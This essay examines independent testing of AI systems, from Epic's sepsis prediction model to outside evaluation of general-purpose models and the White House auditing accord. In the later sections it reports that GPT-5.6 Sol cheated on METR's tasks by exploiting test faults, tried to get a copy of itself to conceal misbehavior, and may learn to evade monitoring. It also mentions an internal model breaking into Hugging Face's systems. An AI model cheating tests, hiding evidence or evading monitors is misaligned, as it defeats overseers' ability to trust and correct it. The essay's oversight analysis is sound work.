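The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who will develop sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who won't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model 1, so Epic's lower figure meant that the model ranked about three in four such pairs correctly.

The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so hospitals can't use it to predict how many alerts they will get. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis patients who set off an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other patients who do. Lowering the threshold raises both. Nurses and doctors probably care most about the share of alerts that are right. That share also depends on how common sepsis is, because a rare condition produces few true alerts even when the model is good.

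### The test at the University of Michigan

The test came about after the university's health system asked Karandeep Singh, a professor of medicine there, to chair a committee overseeing its use of machine learning. He noticed how little the sellers of such tools disclosed. The hospital had already licensed Epic's model, but no outsider had checked its accuracy.

Singh and his colleagues examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient met the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance criteria, or had a sepsis diagnosis along with signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7%.

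The study came out in June 2021 and put the AUC at 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the other results at the hospital's threshold, a score of six. Sensitivity was 33%, the false-alarm rate was 17%, and 12% of alerts were right. For 1,000 hospital stays, these rates work out as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
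|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff would therefore have to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis, and two-thirds of the sepsis cases would produce no alert at all. (Healthcare Innovation gives 15 patients instead of eight, but that figure doesn't fit the study's other results.)

In about 17 of the 22 cases with a correct alert, the patient received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards, so the doctors had apparently noticed the problem without the model. Of the 181 alerts per 1,000 stays, therefore, only about five might have changed a patient's treatment. Another 18 or so patients with sepsis got neither an alert nor timely antibiotics.

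### Why the figures differed

Singh first blamed Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had it, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Under this definition, a patient whose sepsis doctors missed might never count as a case, and if the model missed it too, that would not count as an error.

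The timing of the predictions also made a large difference. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The model uses the order in the patient's record as a sign of risk, and the score jumps at 12:15. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 2 p.m., a test that includes the 12:15 score counts it as a warning almost two hours early, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage.

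Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They scored the same model three times and changed only which predictions they counted:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
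| Those before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these stays, so doctors who picked patients at random would have been right about as often as the alerts in the last row. That row describes the usual situation, because in 85% of the sepsis cases doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

An AUC below 0.5 would mean that the model did worse than a coin toss, which seems too harsh a judgment because the model has less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also used each patient's highest score in the period they counted, and that period was probably often longer for patients without sepsis, which gave their scores more time to peak. A separate study in 2023 reached a similar conclusion by a different method. EHRIntelligence reports that clinicians first acted on a suspected infection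 a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the higher, more accurate thresholds.

The patients differed too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. In a later comparison of four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis for all, the original model's AUC was 0.65 at one and 0.84, slightly better than Epic had advertised, at another. The choice of hospital could therefore account for the whole gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. The choice of which predictions to count could also account for it, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

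### What Epic could have found for itself

Epic's product team could have discovered the timing problem itself. It had chosen the model's inputs, so it knew that they included antibiotics, and it defined the start of sepsis by when a clinician intervened, so it had those times in its data. It could have discarded every prediction made after the first relevant order and recalculated the AUC.

The problem with the definition was harder to spot, because a software engineer may not know how unreliable billing codes are, though a doctor on the team probably would have. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), that Sepsis-3, now an international standard definition, did not exist when the company developed the first model. That may explain the original choice, but Sepsis-3 came out in 2016, two years before the model's release, so Epic had time to test the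 model against it.

The team could not have learned from three health systems how the model would perform at Michigan, but it could have asked a few other customers to run the model without alerts and compare its scores with what happened to the patients. More than half of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's software, so few companies were better placed to arrange this. It isn't publicly known whether Epic tried any of these tests. Most of what went wrong came at the first of the four steps, looking in the right place, and the team had the data it needed for that step.

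### Epic's reply

Epic said that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration and ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. According to the company's statement, quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give attending doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

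Michigan's operations committee had chosen a threshold of six, within Epic's recommended range of five to eight. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would have missed more than 67% of cases and delayed the alerts, often until after the doctors had acted. The choice of threshold can't explain the fall in AUC from at least 0.76 to 0.63, because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

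Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. These are the five per 1,000 in the example above, and treating five patients sooner could well justify the extra work if staff can keep up with the alerts. The company rejected the charge of secrecy, since customers can see the full formula and the accuracy measurements. Patients, and outside researchers without a customer's access, could not use this information to check Epic's claims.

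Singh's criticism of Epic was milder than that in many headlines. He said the company "isn't wrong" in its analysis and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently, though he considered Epic's definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

### The revised model

The 2021 figures describe a model that Epic has since replaced. Epic began work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study can't have prompted the revision, though it may have influenced it. The version Epic released in 2022 uses the Sepsis-3 definition and a more flexible type of model. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic had started recommending in its documents that the model be trained on a hospital's own data before clinical use.

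*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, after each had adjusted the model to its own patients. The outside researchers found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported, and the new model beat the old one at every site. Singh and Andrew Wong had also worked on the 2021 study, which makes the favorable result more convincing.

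| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of patients with alerts who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The false-alarm rate at Michigan was 17%, the same as in 2021, but sensitivity was 60%, up from 33%. This comparison is rough because the definitions and patients differed. The new model also depends much less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues measured it against the first sign that clinicians had recognized sepsis, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03.

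The last row of the table is less encouraging. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, because such scores are unreliable. That excluded the patients who already met the sepsis criteria within that hour, who made up 30% of all cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of the total. The test may also have made the model look more accurate than it was, because the Sepsis-3 label requires that doctors ordered antibiotics and a culture, and an alert may have led them to do so. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched models, which suggests that this effect was small.

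Staff still face many false alarms and would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The model's measured accuracy also depends on whether testers judge it by patient or by individual prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many researchers judge such models by patient. Wong and colleagues used both methods, and at Emory the AUC was 0.90 by patient and 0.76 by prediction. The patient-level figure indicates how well the model picks out the right patients over a whole stay, but the prediction-level figure is more useful to a nurse deciding whether to worry about the current score.

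Accuracy is also only part of what a hospital wants to know, since a mediocre alert can help if it makes someone check a patient sooner. Some evidence suggests that even the original model helped patients. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*, the director says that MetroHealth's emergency department gave septic patients antibiotics almost an hour faster with the model, and that those patients had shorter stays and lived longer. Epic has also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. Neither the Michigan studies nor Wong and colleagues' study of the new version measured whether the alerts saved lives.

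By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025. More than 100 health care organizations still had the old one, so the 2021 results are still relevant to their patients.

### Outside evidence on Epic's other tools

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that the average AUC was consistently lower than Epic's own, for other models as well as the sepsis model. The sepsis model averaged 0.65, the unplanned readmission model 0.70 and the mortality model 0.76. For all three, the pooled result fell below the range of uncertainty around Epic's figure.

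Epic replied, fairly, that most of the studies covered first-generation models. Hospitals that suspect a problem may also be more likely to test a tool and publish the result, which would pull the average down. The review covers only one vendor, so it can't show how far medical AI companies in general overstate their products' accuracy. This sort of comparison is even harder for general-purpose AI models, which have no single outcome like sepsis to check their answers against.

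Outside evidence also tends to come late. The first independent test of the sepsis model appeared about three years after its release, and the first large test of the revised version at several health systems took more than three years to appear. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly start using such tools without validating them.

### Testing where the system is used

Singh told ContagionLive, in *Evaluation of sepsis prediction tool raises questions about proprietary tools*, that without an independent evaluation it is hard to know how far to trust a model's confidential information sheet. The Michigan researchers were independent of Epic. Their hospital was Epic's customer, whereas in an ordinary audit the company under review pays the auditor. Facebook could have dropped PwC over a harsh report, but Epic could hardly replace Michigan's researchers with more agreeable ones.

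Finding out how many sepsis cases the model missed required patient data and clinical knowledge as well as independence from Epic. A consulting firm with no ties to Epic and no patients could have read the information sheet and perhaps the formula, but it could not have counted the missed cases from those. The hospital had the model's scores, the times of the doctors' orders and the outcomes for tens of thousands of stays. Its researchers also knew that billing codes are a poor guide to who has sepsis, and that an order for a blood culture usually means someone already suspects an infection.

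The hospital could also act on what it learned without Epic's consent. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that the university paused the alerts in April 2020, more than a year before the study came out, because nurses had complained that there were too many. OpenAI's testers had similar doubts about the flattering update to ChatGPT but could not turn it off. Like the hospital, a retailer that buys a shopping chatbot from a supplier can test the chatbot on its own catalogue and turn it off if the answers are bad.

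Few customers have staff like Michigan's, however. An editorial published with the 2021 study urged health systems to employ data scientists who can evaluate such models. A small hospital may not be able to afford one, and another hospital's results are only a rough guide. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Emory, but the threshold had to be 14 to catch the same share at Michigan, so a hospital with patients like Michigan's would miss many more cases if it copied Emory's setting.

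## General-purpose AI models: what developers report and what outside testers find

Few companies that buy a general-purpose AI model can test it as Michigan's researchers tested Epic's sepsis model. Most rely on what the developer publishes at release, usually in a document called a model card or system card, and on what outsiders find later. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares these two sources. It covers 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, such as academic papers and leaderboards. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties.

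The researchers scored each report for detail on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A report got 0 for a subject it did not cover and 1 for a vague remark, such as "we check for bias". A concrete result with little explanation got 2, and one with enough detail to interpret it got 3. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third parties' reports averaged 2.64.

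### What the scores measure

The scores describe what developers and outsiders published, which may differ from what they tested. A developer that spent months looking for privacy leaks but published nothing would get 0. Reuel and colleagues did not judge whether the tests were sound, so a badly designed test with a full description would get 3.

The study's method of finding sources also favored third parties. It scored every developer's report on all seven subjects, but it found outside papers by searching for each subject in turn, so a paper on bias was in the sample because it covered bias. Suppose a developer fully describes its tests for bias and privacy and omits the other five subjects. Its report scores (3 + 3) / 7, or 0.86. An academic paper on bias with the same level of detail would apparently score 3, since third parties could hardly have averaged 2.64 if papers on one subject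 had also received zeros for the other six. The study also included only outside papers that were peer-reviewed, and reviewers usually insist on a proper account of the method.

The overall average of 0.77 is puzzling because the study gives the same average for release reports by academic developers alone. Companies and nonprofits each averaged 0.56 and governments 0.36, so the overall average must be lower than 0.77. The study's quarterly figures work out at about 0.56 for all 186 release reports. The 0.77 figure may include results that developers published after release.

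Outsiders probably publish more detail on the subjects they choose, but the study can't show how much more. It also found that outsiders mostly test popular models, especially American ones, followed by Chinese ones. A company that builds its chatbot on a little-known model may find no outside tests of it.

Some facts can come only from the developer. An outsider can measure a model's bias by questioning it, but cannot find out this way what the developer paid its content moderators or how much electricity the training used. Only 15 of the 186 developers' reports (about 8%) mentioned the working conditions of data workers and moderators, and third parties published almost nothing on the subject. Developers can lack information too. One interviewee said that some suppliers of computing power would not reveal a data center's zip code, which makes its emissions hard to estimate.

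### The decline in reporting on bias and environmental cost

The study's quarterly figures give these yearly averages for the reports that developers released with their models:

| Year | Models | Bias | Environmental cost | Sensitive content | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
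| January–September 2025 | 47 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

New developers that never reported much may account for part of the decline, but established companies also cut back. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the latest release in the study, and Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. Reporting on environmental impact did not recover, but reporting on bias may be recovering. Its average rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the final quarter, though that quarter covered only 11 models.

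Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at for-profit and nonprofit developers in September 2025 to find out why the gaps existed. One said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said that companies did not want to look bad on the environment, "so they just don't report anything". One interviewee at a company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

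Ten people cannot represent the whole industry, but their remarks are easier to believe because they are unflattering to their employers. The remarks also fit the scores, which were better for reporting on sensitive content. Interviewees explained that a chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses the company that sells it. Similarly, American chemical companies' self-assessment seemed to do more about accidents, which cost the companies money, than about emissions.

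Some gaps have more innocent causes. Interviewees mentioned a shortage of research staff and of good tests, particularly for privacy and labor. These shortages can't explain the drop in environmental reporting, because developers had done such reporting in 2022.

### Access to GPT-5 before its release

Reuel and colleagues left out reports by outsiders who work with a developer, because those reports mostly concern dangers such as biological weapons. These outsiders often test a model before release, when their findings can still change the launch. They are second parties, though they usually call themselves independent or third-party evaluators.

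OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4. The record for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, is unusually full. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists nine outside testers, including the British and American government institutes, SecureBio, which tests whether models can help with biological weapons, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested whether GPT-5 could automate AI research or sabotage people's work.

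Microsoft's AI red team was the only one of the nine groups with psychosocial harms on its list, and Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI. The outside tests still concentrated on weapons, hacking and loss of control, although OpenAI had withdrawn its sycophantic update only four months earlier.

No tester had continuous access for more than three weeks. Some could use a version with the safety filters turned off, or one trained only to be helpful, which shows what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. OpenAI supplied both early versions and final candidates. But the outside tests finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely among its own staff, too late to prevent harm from that internal use.

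OpenAI also controlled much of what the public could read. The testers signed non-disclosure agreements and needed approval to publish anything from the period before release. OpenAI summarized their findings in the system card, let them check the facts, and had the final say on the text. METR published its own full report, in which it disclosed that it had needed approval for the post from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. No other report on METR's website at the time had that condition. After the release, anyone could test the public version and publish without asking.

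The institute's comparison covers seven other models of 2025, though much of the information comes from the companies' own survey answers:

| Model | Outside testers | Longest access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Nine named | Two to three weeks | OpenAI's approval needed for tests before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two named | Not stated | By the testers, after Anthropic's review |
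| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | Three to five weeks | Google's own experts rated the results and wrote them up |
| Grok 4 | Not named | More than five weeks | By the testers, after xAI's review |
| GLM-4.6 | One named, a Chinese government academy | Not stated | By the testers, without approval after release |
| Llama 4, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | – | – |

The developer of Grok 4 gave its testers the longest access but did not disclose who they were, so readers cannot judge their skill or independence.

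The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has stricter written requirements. Companies that sign it must have qualified outsiders test their models for the most serious risks, and must give them enough access, information, time and resources. The companies may not store or analyze the testers' questions without permission, since a developer that knew the questions could train the model to pass. A company is excused from outside testing if its model is comparable to one already proven safe, or if it cannot find evaluators after a reasonable effort. The second exception could matter a lot while there are so few evaluators.

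### The fault SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI still gave outsiders only about three weeks to test its new flagship model in late 2026. SecureBio received the model on October 26 and sent preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

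To guard against biological misuse, OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate filters that block them. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the filters turned off and found that it refused only about 2% of requests in one set of hazardous tasks. Earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the set.

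The versions with full public safeguards had blocked every request even before the fix. The fault would have mattered only if someone had got past the filters or OpenAI had turned them off for a trusted customer. It was still worth fixing, because a second layer is meant to work when the first one fails. The perfect score after the fix comes from the same tasks that exposed the fault, so it is weaker evidence about dangerous requests that SecureBio did not try.

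SecureBio could find the fault because OpenAI had given it a version without filters and it had results from earlier models to compare. A tester with only the public product would have seen every request refused and concluded that nothing was wrong. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's staff had already noticed the problem.

SecureBio chose its own methods and published its findings on December 2. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the British government's report on the model's hacking ability with its cyber safeguards disabled, came out a day earlier. For the first two weeks after the release, customers had to rely largely on what OpenAI had chosen to include in its system card. The card covered some outside work, including a Sequitur Research test of how much simulated laboratory work the model could do by itself. *Biosecurity Evals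 in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's description of that test.

### What OpenAI's staff knew about GPT-5.6 Sol

For GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June, OpenAI's own monitoring revealed more than outside testing did. METR normally estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks by exploiting faults in the test, for example to find hidden answers. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

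The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11 hours (95% range: 5 to 40) |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (95% range: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, partly from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

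OpenAI had also been monitoring how its staff used the model. It found, and told METR about, several incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. A few weeks of outside testing would probably not have produced the same incidents, because the testers gave the model set tasks while OpenAI's employees used it for real work. Meta's employees noticed Muse's faults for a similar reason.

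METR found this reassuring, since a company that detects and reports crude misbehavior would probably detect worse. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on what OpenAI chose to share, and METR had no way to count the incidents the monitoring missed. METR warned that a future model with a cleaner record might have learned to avoid detection. It said a traditional test before release could not settle the question, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

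OpenAI again had to approve METR's post. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing conclusions that relied on private information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

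Such candor is valuable because METR depends on the companies' cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models from March 2023 to September 2026, the latest on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The developers took part in 12 of them, and the other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which anyone could download and run. METR accepts access to the models and free use of them, but no payment for the work.

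A developer can withdraw both. Adan and colleagues found that this kind of dependence also limited evaluators in Africa. In 12 African evaluation projects, and in joint tests by ten government institutes, evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing power, data and model access it relied on had at most partial independence.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outside tester who works inside the company could see more of what its staff see. METR has tried a version of this, assessing whole companies without waiting for a launch. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers provided their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. The companies decided how much of this information METR could publish.

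On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators desks, badges and laptops at OpenAI, and the right to publish. According to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026), the company's announcement ten days later named no partner and said only that evaluators might come to its offices for the most sensitive work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one of OpenAI's published principles for outside assessors was that the company should have time to fix the problems they find before they publish.

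In November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four groups in its embedded assessment pilot. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, which was to start six weeks of work at OpenAI's offices in early December. Transluce's staff may use a handful of models, read the models' raw reasoning, and examine some of OpenAI's unpublished tests for deception and similar faults. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each staff member. Transluce accepts no payment.

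Transluce has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI may ask it to remove private information. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was an internal one. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, including any about internal models.

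The terms also let Transluce disclose what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for Apollo's team of six, who will spend four months at the company. PwC's assessments of Facebook would have been much easier to judge if PwC had published similar disclosures. Readers would have known, for instance, whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica.

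Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise. In six weeks inside the company, an assessor should still learn things that no outside test could reveal, such as which questions OpenAI's own tests leave out.

Anthropic's arrangement gives its evaluators a much larger financial interest. Constantin reports that Anthropic will embed staff from Accenture, a consulting firm it is paying at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also a major customer for Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic wrote that the money should come from a shared fund or a government, but that neither source existed yet. A shared fund would resemble the central pool that paid auditors in the Gujarat experiment.

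### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

A competing developer already has the staff, computers and knowledge that a good tester needs. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models, and both published the results. OpenAI (2025) described the exercise as the first of its kind.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that no model was egregiously misaligned, meaning that none seriously pursued its own aims against people's wishes. But the tests, run in simulated settings with some safeguards turned off, did find worrying behavior. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with harmful requests than Anthropic's comparable Claude models. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, however, behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures.

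Anthropic's finding that a rival's model behaved better than its own is easier to trust than its unfavorable findings about the rival, because Anthropic had no commercial reason to report it. But the companies were not fully independent, since each knew that the other was about to publish results on its models. That gave both a reason to be fair and perhaps also a reason to be gentle. Inspectors from American nuclear plants were in a similar position.

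Anthropic, quoted by VentureBeat, argued for such exchanges on the grounds that there are too many possible test scenarios for one research team to explore. Littlewood and colleagues' railway experiment showed the advantage of combining different methods, but that advantage may be smaller here if the two companies' researchers share blind spots.

The exercise covered models that were already public, so it could not delay a launch. Testing before release would mean showing an unfinished product to a competitor, who could then delay the launch by reporting a minor fault as serious.

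### Testers without a contract

Testers who have no agreement with the developer can publish without anyone's approval, and there can be far more of them. Together they know about more subjects and speak more languages than any hired team. Outsiders found different flaws in Chromium than its own engineers did. Similarly, a nurse, a locksmith or a parent might recognize a harmful answer that an AI researcher would accept.

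A developer's terms of service may forbid outside safety tests. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarizes a review of seven leading developers' policies, which found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Leading companies' terms prohibited attempts to get around a model's safeguards, even to test whether the safeguards worked. Researchers risked losing their accounts or being sued, and companies had suspended some who reported flaws.

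Researchers need an account to test ChatGPT or Claude, so a suspension stops their work, whereas they can keep testing a downloaded model without the developer's consent. A researcher who fears a ban will avoid the questions most likely to cause one, which are often the ones most worth asking. In the table of invented figures for the retailer's chatbot, this would lower the outsider's chance of looking in the right place, which was already the outsider's weakest step.

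In 2023, several AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. *Lab Behavior & Industry* summarizes an assessment that scored 16 companies on these and later pledges. Their average score for reporting by third parties was 34%. OpenAI received full marks, and half the companies received zero.

Stanford HAI proposes a safe harbor, a commitment not to punish people who test in good faith. Many companies' policies and safeguards from the US Justice Department already give similar protection to researchers who look for ordinary security flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for the same protection in AI. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, also supported safe harbors for outside evaluators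 and protection for whistleblowers.

The main difficulty is deciding who is acting in good faith. A developer that sees somebody trying to extract dangerous instructions cannot tell from the questions alone whether the person is a researcher or a criminal. Companies could ask researchers to register before a risky test, or could reinstate accounts after an appeal. Registration would exclude some ordinary users, who are valuable as uncontracted testers because they are numerous and varied. But most of them would not be running risky tests, and they should not need protection to ask a chatbot about something like car seats.

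### Where to report a flaw

A person who finds a flaw may not know whom to tell. Suppose a parent discovers that a retailer's chatbot recommends an unsafe car seat. The fault could lie with the retailer's catalogue or with the AI model, which dozens of other retailers may also be using. A report to the retailer would not reach those other retailers, and a report through the model developer's security form might be rejected because the flaw doesn't involve an attack.

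Longpre and colleagues examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including forms run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many researchers did not know the forms existed. Some forms accepted only security flaws, and others accepted only certain kinds of incident. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields.

The study also consulted 49 experts, who disagreed about how long a form should be. People who report flaws want to finish quickly, but the staff who receive the reports want details. For example, an engineer at Anthropic may be unable to reproduce a problem without knowing which version of Claude gave the answer, in which mode, and whether the user used Claude through Anthropic's website or another company's product.

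Longpre and colleagues built a reporting system, FLARE-AI, as a compromise. Its form has six required fields and asks for more details only when an earlier answer makes them relevant. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw and can send one report to several developers, security organizations and incident databases. That would work well for the car seat example, provided someone at each destination reads the report. Longpre and colleagues tested the form with experienced researchers and revised it based on their feedback, but have not shown that it leads to more flaws being fixed.

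A person who finds that a model produces sexual images of children may commit a crime by saving one as evidence for a report. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on such material.

### The developers' objections

Developers accept that outside testing is useful but resist letting it replace their own. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, argues that outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" internal work. It recommends matching the timing and depth of each test to the model's risk. It also suggests that outsiders could repeat a company's own tests to confirm the results.

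One objection to outside testing is that repeating a developer's test exactly may require trade secrets or a version of the model without safeguards, and each additional person with access could leak them. METR agrees that developers may reasonably check a report for confidential information. This risk is a good reason to restrict technical details, but not to let a company's communications staff approve the conclusions. A reviewer with no stake in the rest of the report could remove the secrets instead.

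Another objection, raised by Frontier Model Forum, is that repeating tests in full takes a great deal of time and computing power, and few organizations can do it rigorously and securely. Having them examine every minor update would waste their time, but a developer can misjudge which updates are minor, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update of April 2025. A set of standard questions that takes little time and computing power, run on every update by a central internal team or an outsider, could help identify which updates deserve a closer look.

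Outsiders can also raise false alarms. The forum notes that small changes in a question's wording can alter a model's answers, and that without common standards, different testers' results are hard to compare. Two of the tests of OpenAI's models could easily have produced misleading headlines. A less careful tester might have announced that GPT-5.6 Sol could do 270 hours of work by itself, without adding that this figure counted cheating, or that GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2% of dangerous biology requests, without adding that this was only with the filters off.

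Giving a developer time to reply before publication would prevent many such mistakes and let it repair a dangerous flaw before criminals learned of it. The reply period needs a limit, because otherwise a company could delay an embarrassing report until it had replaced the model, and then dismiss the findings as out of date.

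## The White House accord: outside auditors hired by the companies

Developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to let outsiders test their models. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies promised President Trump that they would all hire outside auditors. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

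The accord creates no legal duties. Trump opposes federal AI legislation and called the agreement "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The vice president also would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

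### Four layers of control and two deadlines

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each check that the controls work. An independent board committee receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

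Meta already has a similar structure for privacy under the Federal Trade Commission's 2020 order, except that the government had a say in choosing the assessor.

Under the accord, the auditor examines the controls, and the models only indirectly. The auditor could report that a company had met its commitment after confirming that the company has software to detect hacking by its models, without having a model attempt a break-in to see whether anyone notices.

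The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
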